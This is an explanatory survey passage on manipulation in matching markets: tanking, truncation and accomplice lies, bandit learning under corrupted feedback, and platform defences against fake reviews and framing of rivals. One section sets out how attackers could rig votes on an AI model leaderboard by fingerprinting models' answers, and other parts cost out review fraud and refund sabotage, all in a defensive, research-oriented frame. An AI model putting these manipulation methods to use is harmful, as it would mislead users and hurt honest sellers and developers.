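The standard way to find a stable matching is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. One side proposes and the other responds:

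1. Every proposer without a partner proposes to their favourite among those who have not yet rejected them.
2. Every responder provisionally keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the others.
3. These steps repeat until nobody has a proposal left to make.

*Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) gives an example with two students, here called Mia and Leo, and two schools with one place each.

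| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | School A | School B |
| Leo | School B | School A |
| School A | Leo | Mia |
| School B | Mia | Leo |

If the students propose, Mia goes to School A and Leo to School B. Each school receives one proposal and keeps it, so the students get their first choices and the schools their second. The matching is stable because Leo prefers School B, even though School A would rather have him. If the schools propose, they get their first choices and the students their second, and that matching is stable too. In general, deferred acceptance gives every proposer the best partner they could have in any stable matching, and every responder the worst.

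If everyone else is honest, no proposer can gain by misreporting preferences, but a responder sometimes can. Suppose the students propose and School A declares that it won't accept Mia. She then proposes to School B, which prefers her to Leo and rejects him, so Leo goes to School A. Economists call shortening a list in this way truncation. Reordering its list would not have helped School A, because it would still have received only Mia's proposal. In larger markets, reordering alone can be enough, as Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak (2025) explain in *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets*.

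Alvin Roth proved that no rule can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best choice for everyone. A platform can make honesty safe for one side by letting that side propose, but the other side then gets the worst partners it could have in any stable matching. Someone on that other side can gain by lying whenever the market has more than one stable matching. If there is only one, nobody on either side can gain by lying. The platform also has to explain the rule, because people in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even when honesty is best, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026).

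### When people learn their preferences from experience

An employer on a freelance platform learns how good a worker is only by hiring them. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) treats this as a bandit problem with several learners, where the employers are the learners and the workers are the arms. When two employers want the same worker, the worker chooses between them. Workers already know which employers they prefer, for instance because of the pay.

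They study two kinds of platform. One assigns workers in rotation for a fixed period, then asks each employer for a ranking, runs deferred acceptance once and keeps the result. Employers can't choose whom they try, so the classical result still holds and each employer does best by ranking workers honestly by the averages it observed. The other platform asks for a new ranking every round and expects employers to rank workers by their UCB scores. Employers have more room to lie on this platform, because a false ranking can change which workers the other employers get, and so what those employers learn.

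Liu, Mania and Jordan prove that an employer still gains little if there is only one stable matching and the others rank honestly. It can get a worker better than its stable partner only while another employer is confusing two workers. Each such confusion lasts for an average of at most

5 + 6 ln T / gap²

rounds, where T is the total number of rounds and the gap is the difference in value between the two workers. Over a million rounds, this comes to about 2,080 rounds for a gap of 0.2 and 33,000 for a gap of 0.05. When there are several stable matchings, they leave open whether an employer could lie its way from its worst stable partner to a better one, which would pay off in every round.

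They also show that one employer's mistake can hurt others permanently.

| Employer | Ranking of workers | Worker | Ranking of employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | X | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | Y, X, Z | Y | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Z, X, Y | Z | 3, 1, 2 |

If the employers propose and rank honestly, all three get their first choice. Now suppose employer 3 has had bad luck with worker Z and ranks X first. Employer 3 proposes to X, who drops employer 1. Employer 1 turns to Y, who drops employer 2. Employer 2 turns to X, who drops employer 3, and employer 3 ends up with Z anyway. The mistake doesn't hurt employer 3, and because it never gets to work with X, it never finds out that it was wrong. Employers 1 and 2, however, are stuck with their second choices. Someone could therefore harm employer 1 by misleading employer 3.

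Many marketplaces have no central system that collects rankings. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule for employers who approach workers directly. Each employer approaches the worker with the highest UCB score, skipping any worker last hired by an employer that the worker prefers to it. Occasionally, an employer repeats its previous choice instead, which keeps employers from getting stuck in a cycle of reacting to each other's choices.

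If all workers rank the employers in the same order, an employer gains only on the order of ln T by departing from this rule, because it can't influence the employers ranked above it. If workers' rankings differ, this limit may not hold. In a market with three employers and three workers, one employer sometimes approaches a worse worker to drive a competitor away from a better one, then hires the better worker two rounds later. With suitable values, its gain grows in proportion to T.

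Stalling is an even simpler trick. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (Kong and Li, 2024) studies markets in which one side can accept several partners. In a common design, all participants try their options in rotation until everyone reports having learned their preferences, and then deferred acceptance begins. A participant who expects a poor partner can keep reporting that it hasn't learned enough. Suppose an employer values three workers at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and its stable partner is the worker it values at 0.1. Rotation gives it an average of 0.5 per round, so stalling for 100,000 rounds gains it 40,000 more than its stable partner would, while the other participants never reach their stable partners.

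Kong and Li remove this incentive by building the learning into deferred acceptance itself. Each employer tries only the workers who haven't rejected it, and only until it knows its favourite among them. It stays with that worker until someone the worker prefers comes along, and then resumes its search. The others no longer have to wait for a staller before settling on their matches. Kong and Li prove that no single participant can get a better final partner by misreporting what it has learned. However, their regret bound is weaker, by a factor of about the number of participants times the total number of places when both sides have the same number of members.

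*Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences* (2020) offers another decentralised method, which makes honesty approximately optimal for finite T and optimal as T approaches infinity.

Short interviews or trial tasks can help both sides of a market learn about each other faster before they commit. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*, Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that, with a central coordinator, two interviews per participant in each round are enough to keep regret from growing with the number of rounds, T. Firms can also leave a place vacant for a round to signal to applicants that they may have changed their minds. But participants can use interviews to make a bad impression on purpose.

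### Making yourself less attractive

Bailey uses "tanking" to mean deliberately lowering your position in someone else's ranking. Suppose School A treats Mia coldly at her interview, and she moves it below School B. Mia and Leo now both propose to School B, which keeps Mia and rejects Leo, so Leo goes to School A. School A gets its favourite student without misreporting anything, and Mia's new ranking honestly reflects her experience.

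A participant can use this method systematically by picking a target, who must be its partner in some stable matching, and being rude enough to put off everyone it likes less than the target. Bailey proves that the stable matchings that remain are exactly those that give it the target or someone better. Truncation, which means cutting everyone below the target from its own list, would have the same effect. A platform therefore can't prevent this effect by requiring complete lists, since a participant can still produce it through rudeness.

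The same limits also apply. Under deferred acceptance, proposers gain nothing by tanking, and nobody can get a partner better than their best stable one. A platform can therefore find out who has a motive to tank by running deferred acceptance twice on the same preferences, with a different side proposing each time. Anyone who gets the same partner both times has only one stable partner and can't gain by tanking alone. Few participants may have more than one stable partner. Liu, Ruan and colleagues point out that random markets where one side outnumbers the other have essentially only one stable matching.

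However, the platform has to run this check before any manipulation occurs. Bailey shows that once responders have nothing left to gain from tanking, the resulting preferences always have a single stable matching. A market may therefore look safe because tanking has already succeeded.

Tanking can also separate two people who would otherwise prefer each other to the partners they get. In one of Bailey's examples, with three participants on each side, a responder puts off two proposers and ends up with her second choice instead of her last. One of the proposers she put off was her first choice, and if she had not put him off, he would have preferred her to the partner he gets. If all responders rank the proposers in the same order, every possible matching can be the outcome of a tanking equilibrium. With five pairs, there are 120 possible matchings.

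Competitors may complain about sabotage because it harms them, but tanking usually doesn't harm them, so their reports are unlikely to reveal it. Bailey proves that if only responders tank and one of them gains, no other responder is worse off. For example, School A's coldness towards Mia also gets School B its first choice, and only the students lose. Instead of relying on these reports, the platform could compare how a school treats the applicants it ranks high and those it ranks low, since a tanking school's own list shows whom it wants to avoid. A gap wouldn't prove intent, because people may naturally be warmer to those they like.

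A platform that predicts good matches gives participants a further reason to behave badly. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that recommends schools based on how earlier students did there. In its example, a school can spend 5 units to raise a student's result from 80 to 100. The school values the result itself, so it gains 95 if it helps the student and 80 if it doesn't. Neglecting the student loses the school 15, but it also worsens the prediction shown to future students of that type, who will then rank the school lower. If the school didn't want those students anyway, the neglect may be worth the loss.

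In simulations with two or ten schools, the schools gained more from such neglect as the predictions became more accurate and students trusted them more. Once one school did this, others had reason to go further. The harm fell unevenly and increased inequality among students.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. American hospitals and medical graduates use a matching system in which applicants propose, so hospitals are the side that could gain by tanking. Applicants say their interview-day experience often influences their rankings. Bailey notes that this shows hospitals have the opportunity but is not evidence that they deliberately use it.

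### Help from the other side

A responder can also ask a proposer to lie. In accomplice manipulation, a proposer misreports its preferences to get a particular responder a better partner, without getting a worse partner itself. In the market with three employers, honest rankings match worker X with employer 1, X's last choice. If X persuades employer 3 to rank X above Z, the same chain of rejections follows as when employer 3 made an honest mistake. X gets employer 2, X's first choice, and employer 3 still gets Z.

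Hosseini and colleagues describe why this is hard to spot. An accomplice never needs to do more than move one name above its real partner in its ranking. As long as the accomplice keeps its partner, the new matching is also stable under everyone's true preferences, so a check for pairs who would rather have each other finds nothing. No responder is worse off, and worker Y gains without doing anything. Employer 3 loses nothing by helping, so a small payment might persuade it.

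When several such pairs try this at once, their responses to each other can cycle indefinitely. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still always exists and give an efficient way to find a stable one, though other equilibria may be unstable.

Lying costs the accomplice, employer 3, nothing if the platform simply asks for a ranking. The platform can instead calculate rankings from completed and paid jobs, so that employer 3 has to hire X and rate the work highly before X can move up.

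### Learning a stable matching despite false feedback

So far the participants have lied about their preferences or influenced someone else's. An outsider can also corrupt the results from which employers learn. Wu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, start from a method called explore-then-Gale-Shapley:

1. All employers approach the same worker until each has been hired once. The order gives every employer a number.
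2. The employers try the workers in rotation, each starting at a different place according to its number, so that no two approach the same worker. They calculate an average and a confidence interval for each worker, and stop when every employer can tell its best workers apart.
3. They run deferred acceptance with the rankings they have learned and keep their partners for good.

The rotation makes the method easy to attack, because an adversary knows in advance when each employer will try its best worker and can corrupt only those results. Corrupting on the order of ln T / gap² rounds is enough to make the employer commit to the wrong partner, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

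If the employers know the corruption budget C, they can widen the intervals, much as FAR does for rankings. After n tries of a worker, the radius is

√(6 ln T / n) + C / n

where C limits the changes to each employer's own results. The next table applies this formula to the set-up in the paper's experiments, with five employers, five workers, a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring workers and 500,000 rounds. It assumes that the observed averages equal the true values.

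| C | Tries of each worker | Rounds of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 39,400 |
| 1,000 | 23,600 | 118,200 |
| 4,000 | 62,100 | 310,600 |

The employers check their intervals only at certain points, so the real wait can be longer.

If C is unknown, the employers can run several copies of the method at different speeds, as in the layered scheme for rankings. But if each employer picked its own copy at random, employers on different copies would often approach the same worker, and those turned away would learn nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore make employer 1 the leader. After every block of d rounds, the leader draws a copy at random, with the same probabilities as in FORC. Over the next few rounds, it tells the others which copy it drew by its choice of workers. All employers then use that copy for the next block. When a slow copy finds its matching, that matching replaces those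 of all faster copies.

Short blocks make employers spend much of their time passing messages, while long blocks let an adversary do more damage whenever the leader draws a slow copy. In theory, the best length is on the order of √(log T), which is about four rounds in the experiments. Blocks of four also did best among the five lengths between one and eight that the researchers compared.

With K workers, and leaving out constants, the regret of each employer is at most

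known C: K × ln T / gap² + K × C / gap

unknown C: K × (ln T)^1.5 × (ln T + C) × (1 / gap² + √(ln T) / gap)

They also prove that in some markets, any method that learns reliably must lose at least on the order of K × ln T / gap + C. They call the method for known C near-optimal, but the C term in its upper bound is K / gap times the one in the lower bound. In the experimental set-up, K / gap is 25, so when C is 4,000, this term is 100,000 in the upper bound and 4,000 in the lower bound.

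In the simulations, both robust methods had less regret than three existing ones when C was 4,000. Knowing C helped, and regret rose with C. As with FORC, the theorem doesn't explain why the layered method did well. The theorem guarantees nearly clean results only for copies that the leader draws with probability below 1/C. With C at 4,000, the fastest of these is copy 12, which gets about 122 of the 500,000 rounds, or 24 tries of each worker. That is far too few to rank the workers, so faster copies must have worked despite more corruption than the proof covers.

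All of this assumes the employers themselves cooperate. The rotation ends only when every employer has learned its ranking, so the stalling Kong and Li describe would work here too, and a dishonest leader could do even more harm. A platform that faces both outside corruption and selfish participants would have to combine the two designs, and neither paper proves the combination works.

### When people care about more than averages

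Kunisetty and Ghosh (2026), in *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory*, extend the method to people who don't judge by averages. According to cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, people give too much weight to rare outcomes. In the paper's experiments, an outcome with a probability of p gets the weight

w(p) = p + 1.5 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p)

Suppose one designer produces brilliant work, worth 1, in 10% of jobs and nothing useful in the rest. Another produces work worth 0.15 in 90% of jobs. The second has the higher average, 0.135 against 0.10. But the formula raises the 10% chance to about 21% and lowers the 90% chance to about 79%, so this employer values the first designer at 0.21 and the second at 0.12. A platform that learned averages would settle on a matching that such employers don't want.

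Overweighting rare events can also make false feedback more powerful, since a few invented successes may count for more than their share. If the budget is known, the part of the regret bound that depends on it is

K × (C / gap)^(1/α)

where α is 1 for a fairly smooth weighting and smaller for one that rises more steeply. With C at 100 and a gap of 0.2, the expression in brackets is 500. At α = 1 it stays 500, and the bound has the same form as that of Wu and colleagues. At α = 1/2 it becomes 250,000.

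Kunisetty and Ghosh test this in a market with three employers and three workers. Each employer values the workers at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but in a different order, so all three can be matched with their favourite. An adversary with a budget of 60,000 per employer suppresses the results of the best workers. The unprotected method settles on a wrong matching and its regret grows linearly, while the regret of both protected methods levels off.

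The layered method did better here than the method that was given C, whereas Wu and colleagues found the opposite. The large budget may explain the difference. By the paper's formula, intervals that allow for a budget of 60,000 need at least 750,000 tries of each worker before they are narrow enough to separate 0.9 from 0.5. The layered method doesn't have to wait for the number of tries that the worst case requires.

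### How far the models fit ride-hailing and freelance work

All the experiments with learning methods in this section used simulated markets. Hosseini and colleagues cite two ride-hailing practices as motivation but give no data on how common they are. In one, drivers collude to create an artificial shortage, which raises prices. In the other, drivers and passengers agree, once the driver has arrived, to do the trip outside the app.

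Coordinated log-offs resemble truncation, because a driver who goes offline refuses everyone for a while. But the drivers want a higher fare rather than a better passenger, and these matching models don't include prices. An agreement to log off is fragile, because a driver who stays online gets the higher fares without giving up any trips. It is more likely to hold where drivers can see who is online, as with sellers who quietly agree to pass nothing on to a platform.

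A platform can make log-offs less profitable by adjusting prices more slowly. Suppose 40 of 50 drivers in an area go offline for ten minutes. A price based on the current number online would respond to a drop from 50 to 10, while one based on the average over the past half hour would respond to a drop to about 37. But the price would also rise more slowly during a real shortage, such as after a concert.

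The models also don't account for matched drivers and passengers who arrange trips outside the app. Stability only means that no unmatched pair would both rather be together, so it doesn't rule out a matched pair bypassing the platform. If the passenger pays $20 through the app and the driver receives $15, both gain by agreeing on $17.50 directly. The platform loses its fee and may also record a cancellation, which could lead it to wrongly infer that one of them is unreliable.

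Freelance platforms are the standard example in this research, and the models do describe one kind of manipulation on them well. Wu and colleagues mention servers that perform far above their real capacity during a test to attract more work. A freelancer could similarly take great care over the first few jobs for each client and then let standards slip. This affects only what each client sees for itself, as the models assume.

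These models fit inflated public ratings less well, because one false review can mislead every employer who reads it. The models also assume that an employer tries the same workers many times. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, an employer needs to try each worker about 7,900 times even if nobody cheats. A company that hands out small labelling tasks might do that, but someone who needs a website won't. For such clients, a platform has to pool the experience of many employers, so a false rating from one of them affects what all the others see.

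## Finding and discounting false accounts without punishing honest sellers

A platform that combines feedback from many users has to decide whose to believe. It can make false accounts harder to create and give less weight to feedback from the ones it finds, but it will sometimes mistake honest users for fakes. A rival can also deliberately cause this mistake by making an honest seller look like a cheat.

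### Making accounts more expensive

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of public votes on AI models, gives a formula for what an attack costs:

⌈N / m⌉ × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + set-up cost

N is the number of false actions, m is the most that one account can take before the platform stops it, and the brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. Suppose a review broker pays $2 for an account and $1 for each review written. If the platform closes each account after one false review, a review costs the broker $3, the price assumed earlier for a site where anyone can post. If the broker can use the same account to review ten sellers, the cost drops to $1.20 per review.

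Accepting reviews only from buyers raises the cost of a false review, in the earlier example to $17 for the seller's own product and $33 for a rival's. It also excludes honest people who got the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere. A minimum account age mainly stops a manipulator from replacing closed accounts overnight, though manipulators may be able to buy old ones. To avoid silencing newcomers, a platform can publish their reviews at once but leave them out of the ranking until their accounts are old enough.

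*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), written by two people who work on fraud at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, argues that fraudsters are easiest to constrain where they collect their money. A script can register thousands of user accounts, and the cost of each falls as the operation grows, but merchant accounts and bank cards don't get cheaper in bulk because they require identity checks. This suggests that marketplaces should check sellers' identities more strictly than reviewers'.

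### Vote rigging on AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, is a well-documented case of how account costs affect manipulation. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score Q such that

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) / s))

where s sets the scale. A high place is valuable publicity for a model's developer, who therefore has much the same motive as a seller.

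In the leaderboard study, simple text classifiers recognized a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most models, so hiding models' names offers little protection. The researchers then added false votes to a simulated leaderboard built from the site's past votes.

| Change in a model's place | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
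| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only on the target model has to ask far more questions than it casts votes, because the site picks which models answer and the target seldom appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker can also benefit from voting when the target doesn't appear. All the scores depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can still change the target's rank. In an idealized simulation with 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

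The leaderboard study estimated that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Requiring logins and limiting each account's activity raise this somewhat. If an account cost $1 and could ask 100 questions, moving from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts, at a cost of $2,060. Rejecting repeated questions would raise the total to roughly $453,000, because the attacker would have to prepare each new question separately, at about $2.20 each. Rejecting repeats doesn't work against developers who can recognize their own model's answers by a hidden watermark.

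Statistical tests caught only careless attackers. One test compares a user's votes with those of typical users. In simulations by Min and colleagues, it detected one of their attacks well until the attacker made about a fifth of its votes look normal. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The leaderboard study proposes publishing slightly altered scores so that the site can detect anyone who copies the public ranking to look normal. Larger alterations make copying easier to detect but misinform everyone else more.

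Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes in which a strong favourite lost. The strictest version cut one attack's gain from ten places to six. But if a model wins 75% of honest votes against another, this filter would discard the 25% it loses and keep only the wins.

All these attacks were simulations. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings. It already used bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and more checks that users are human.

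### Finding accounts that act together

A broker who reuses accounts saves money but leaves a pattern, because the same accounts keep reviewing the same clients' products. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, look for such patterns in the network of accounts and the products they have reviewed. In its simplest form, the FRAUDAR algorithm scores any group of accounts and products by

reviews within the group / (accounts + products in the group)

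If 20 accounts all review the same ten products, the score is 200 reviews divided by 30 accounts and products, or 6.7. The score is only 1.3 for 200 ordinary buyers who wrote 400 reviews of 100 products. FRAUDAR starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes least to the score, and returns the highest-scoring group found along the way. That group's score is always at least half the highest possible.

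Fraudsters often also review popular products to look like ordinary customers. These extra reviews don't help them here, because they fall outside the group and leave its score at 6.7. To avoid flagging products that are merely popular, the full version gives each review a weight of 1 / log(d + 5), where d is the number of reviews the product has. A review of a product with 20 reviews counts more than twice as much as one of a product with 2,000.

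Hooi and colleagues also calculate how much fraud can go undetected. On TripAdvisor data, 50 false accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 businesses are certain to escape detection only if they post reviews for less than 2% of the possible account-business pairs, or about one false review per business. The calculation assumes that at least half of each business's reviews are false, so it doesn't cover a seller who adds 20 false reviews to 80 honest ones.

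In a network of 41.7 million Twitter users, FRAUDAR flagged 4,031 accounts that followed most of the same 4,313 others. Reviewers labelled a sample without knowing which accounts had been flagged. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the other flagged accounts may have been fakes that looked normal, but a platform that suspended the whole group would have had no visible evidence against a large share of it.

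FRAUDAR does worse when cheats work in small, separate rings. *CABAL* (2026) simulated reviewers of scientific papers who collude to get assigned each other's work. In two tests, FRAUDAR found 83% and 87% of the colluders, but only by flagging about 70% of all reviewers. When it used only the strongest expressions of interest in a paper, it flagged far fewer reviewers but found just 33% and 19% of the colluders.

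He and Loh add a second kind of evidence, a weak signal such as a shared device or the use of a promotional code. Such a signal is common among fraudsters but also occurs among honest users, so it proves little about any one account. They group the accounts by who received their business. For a recipient with t transactions, s of which carry the signal, they calculate

p̃ = (s + M × p) / (t + M)

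z = (p̃ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t)

where p is the signal's share across the platform and M is the average number of transactions per recipient. The M terms pull small samples towards the average. In the illustrative cases below, p is 5% and M is 50.

| Product | Reviews | From accounts with the signal | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 paid reviews and 80 honest ones | 100 | 24 | 5.8 |
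| Large campaign | 1,000 | 500 | 62 |

At Grab, ordinary traffic produced scores of up to about 30, so He and Loh recommend acting only on scores above 40. A platform using that threshold would not act against the seller with 20 paid reviews.

The method's test case was a real fraud in which thousands of false accounts used promotional codes to pay for fictitious trips with colluding drivers. Blocking everyone who used a code would have produced more than 20,000 alerts in one day, only 16% of them correct. With grouping by driver and a threshold of 10, the method flagged 3,650 users. Analysts confirmed 3,322 of these as fraudsters, which is 91% of the flagged users and over 99% of the known fraudsters. Raising the threshold to 40 increased precision to 94%, but the method then missed about a tenth of the fraudsters.

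On public Amazon data with artificial fraud added, 92% of the accounts the method flagged were fake, compared with 78% for FRAUDAR, which didn't have the weak signal. Counting suspicious transactions gave 57%, because popular honest products collect many such transactions by chance. He and Loh expect the method to work on fake reviews too, but haven't tested this.

Newer graph models learn suspicious patterns from labelled examples. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the timing of reviews with measures of how varied an account's connections are and how often they repeat. The model found 86.4% of fake reviewers on Amazon data and 85.8% on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social shopping platform. Its lead over other models on Amazon was largest for products with fewer than 50 reviews, where a few false reviews do the most damage.

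### Letting accounts earn their influence

A platform can also limit the damage without deciding which accounts are false. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, let an account move predictions only as far as its past ratings have proved useful. Their influence limiter works like this:

1. Before a user tries an item, the platform records how much each earlier rating moved its prediction for that user.
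2. When the user rates the item, the platform checks whether each of those changes made the prediction more accurate or less.
3. An account's allowance rises when it helped and falls when it did harm. Its next rating can't do more harm than the allowance permits.

Every account starts with an allowance of c / n, where n is the number of false accounts the platform wants to withstand and c is the most total damage it will accept. Each account can do at most c / n of net damage, so n false accounts together can do at most c, however many honest raters there are.

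Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, error is the distance between the prediction and the user's rating, n is 1,000 and c is 10. A new account can move its first prediction by up to 0.01. If that brings the prediction closer to what the user reports, the limit doubles to 0.02. In the best case it keeps doubling, and after seven useful ratings the account can move predictions freely. To withstand a million false accounts, a thousand times as many, with the same c, the platform would start each account at 0.00001, and an honest rater would need 17 useful ratings in the best case, ten more than before.

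Resnick and Sami prove that a loss of order log(n / c) is unavoidable, because an informed newcomer at first looks the same as a lucky guesser. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of false accounts, so a platform that limits influence must still make accounts expensive enough to cap n.

For a marketplace, the main weakness is that the limit applies to net harm. A rival could earn influence by rating other sellers' products accurately, then use it all in one attack. The platform's predictions would be better overall, but the targeted seller would still be harmed. The limiter also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, and Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker can often foresee how a rating will distort later predictions.

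*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a related protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users, and this guarantee holds even for separate groups with incompatible tastes.

### How many honest reviewers a detector flags

Suppose a platform has one million reviews, 5% of them false. Its detector finds 90% of the false reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

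- It catches 45,000 of the 50,000 false reviews.
- It flags 9,500 of the 950,000 honest reviews.

About one flagged review in six is therefore honest. If each reviewer wrote only one review, the platform would accuse 9,500 honest people. If each wrote ten and the errors were independent, a platform that closed accounts after a single flag would lose nearly 10% of its honest reviewers.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common fakes are. Published tests usually contain a far higher share of fakes than real platforms do. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025) reports 92.8% precision, but 37% of its test reviews were computer-generated. Its classifier wrongly flagged 90 of 2,063 genuine reviews (4.4%).

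*JARVIS* (2026) describes a detector that Lu, Li and colleagues tested on 300,000 reviews from JD.com, a large Chinese retailer. For each review, the detector finds the 25 most similar reviews, adds others that share a user, device or internet address, and has a language model judge the evidence. Its precision was 98.8% and its recall 90.1%, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for the system JD.com was already using.

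The next table applies the published error rates to the same one million reviews, 5% of them false. The false-positive rates for JARVIS and the graph model of Zhang and colleagues are estimates that assume half of the test items were false. The graph model classifies reviewers rather than reviews, so its row covers one million reviewers.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Fakes caught | Honest items flagged | Honest share of flags |
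|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
| JARVIS | 90.1% | 1.1% | 45,050 | 10,400 | 19% |
| Text classifier | 95.0% | 4.4% | 47,500 | 41,400 | 47% |
| Graph model, Amazon data | 86.4% | 6.8% | 43,200 | 64,600 | 60% |

The text classifier has the highest recall, yet nearly half the reviews it flagged on such a platform would be honest.

A platform can set the false-positive rate in advance with a permutation test. The platform shuffles its records many times to see what scores arise by chance, then flags only groups that score higher than nearly all the shuffled versions. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) used this method to keep false positives below 1% for groups of various sizes. The actual rate can be higher than intended if the shuffling removes innocent patterns. Friends who shop together, for example, can look coordinated when the platform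 compares them with random strangers.

Precision can also be underestimated because proof of fraud arrives late. In a second Grab case, involving stolen credit cards, only 81 of 466 flagged users were on the police's list, a precision of 17%. About 15 months later, He and Loh checked a random 20 of the other 385 and found that Grab had deactivated all of them. They estimate that the true precision was at least 87%. A platform can measure its own precision by auditing a random sample of flagged accounts. It also has to audit some unflagged accounts to estimate how many fakes it misses.

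Checking all 54,500 flags in the first example by hand would take about 4,500 hours at five minutes each. In live use at JD.com, JARVIS cut manual checking time by 75%, and the same reduction here would leave about 1,100 hours. Lu and colleagues let the system act automatically only in high-risk cases, and people decide the medium-risk ones. Before blocking anyone, Grab's analysts review drivers or merchants instead of individual users, which reduced one day's 3,196 flagged users to 59 cases. Users can also appeal.

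### Getting a rival punished

Even a perfect detector of false feedback doesn't reveal who paid for it. Grouping suspicious accounts by recipient identifies the product that received the feedback, but its seller may be the victim. A rival can exploit this by buying fake praise for an honest seller and making it easy to spot.

Suppose the platform automatically suspends the honest seller for two weeks. If the suspension diverts as many sales as in the earlier sabotage example, the rival makes $640, before any penalty, from 20 false reviews that cost $60. A harsher automatic penalty deters sellers from faking their own reviews, but it also makes framing a competitor more profitable.

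False complaints can have the same effect. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reported that a seller on Amazon's British marketplace alleged in mid-2026 that a competitor had used a few buyer accounts to place orders, demand refunds and leave one-star feedback, then to claim that the goods were counterfeit. The seller sent Amazon invoices, and Amazon restored the product within days. The accounts then placed more orders, cancelled them within hours and were still able to leave one-star feedback. Three days after restoring the product, Amazon suspended the seller's whole account.

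Amazon's forum representative called the concerns serious but had almost no access to information about buyers. The representative also offered another explanation: some brands require written permission to sell their goods, so an account can stay under review after the product is back on sale, even if invoices prove the goods are genuine. The public thread doesn't show which explanation is right.

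*Three Amazon buyers returned nearly $3,000 of toys, seller says* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar complaint that a seller posted on Amazon's US forums. The seller reported that one buyer placed four orders for the same item within about a minute, then requested refunds on all of them. The seller also reported overlapping delivery addresses and uniform negative reviews, and concluded that competitors were responsible. The seller named no competitor and published only a redacted table of orders as evidence. By October 4, 2026, the thread showed no reply from Amazon.

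Both allegations describe a cheap way to attack, though neither proves sabotage. Amazon may withdraw selling rights when more than 1% of a seller's orders have negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a credit card chargeback. Returns alone don't count, but the negative feedback that comes with them does. A seller with 300 orders, including the attacker's, exceeds that limit after four bad ones, while a seller with 30,000 needs 301. Refunds make the attack cheaper. In the earlier calculation, sabotage on a buyers-only site lost $270, mostly because buying the rival's $33 product 20 times cost $660. If refunds returned all of that, and the attacker spent only $3 per review on accounts and writing, it would make a profit of $330, as much as on an open site.

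Appeals have limits too. PPC Land reports that in July 2025, Amazon began accepting seller feedback without written comments and closed the standard appeal route for those ratings. Sellers can still report a violation, but that requires more evidence. Since October 2025, some sellers have been able to challenge a failed appeal up to three times in six months, and Amazon promises a decision within 48 hours. These challenges help only after Amazon has acted, whereas the British seller wanted protection during an attack.

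### Removing, discounting or suspending

A product has 80 honest reviews that average four stars and 20 false five-star reviews. The detector flags 18 of the false ones and one honest four-star review. In the base-rate example, a flagged review had a 17% chance of being honest, so the platform could also keep flagged reviews and count each as 17% of a review.

| Response | Average rating | If the seller bought the praise | If a rival planted it |
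|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.20 | Keeps the benefit | Gains slightly |
| Discount flagged reviews to 17% | 4.06 | Keeps a little of the benefit | Loses most of one honest review |
| Remove flagged reviews | 4.02 | Keeps almost none of the benefit | Loses one honest review |
| Suspend the seller | None | Loses all sales | Loses all sales |

Removing or discounting fake reviews, whether positive or negative, brings an innocent seller back to about the right rating, so a rival gains nothing by planting them. This makes both responses much safer to automate than suspension.

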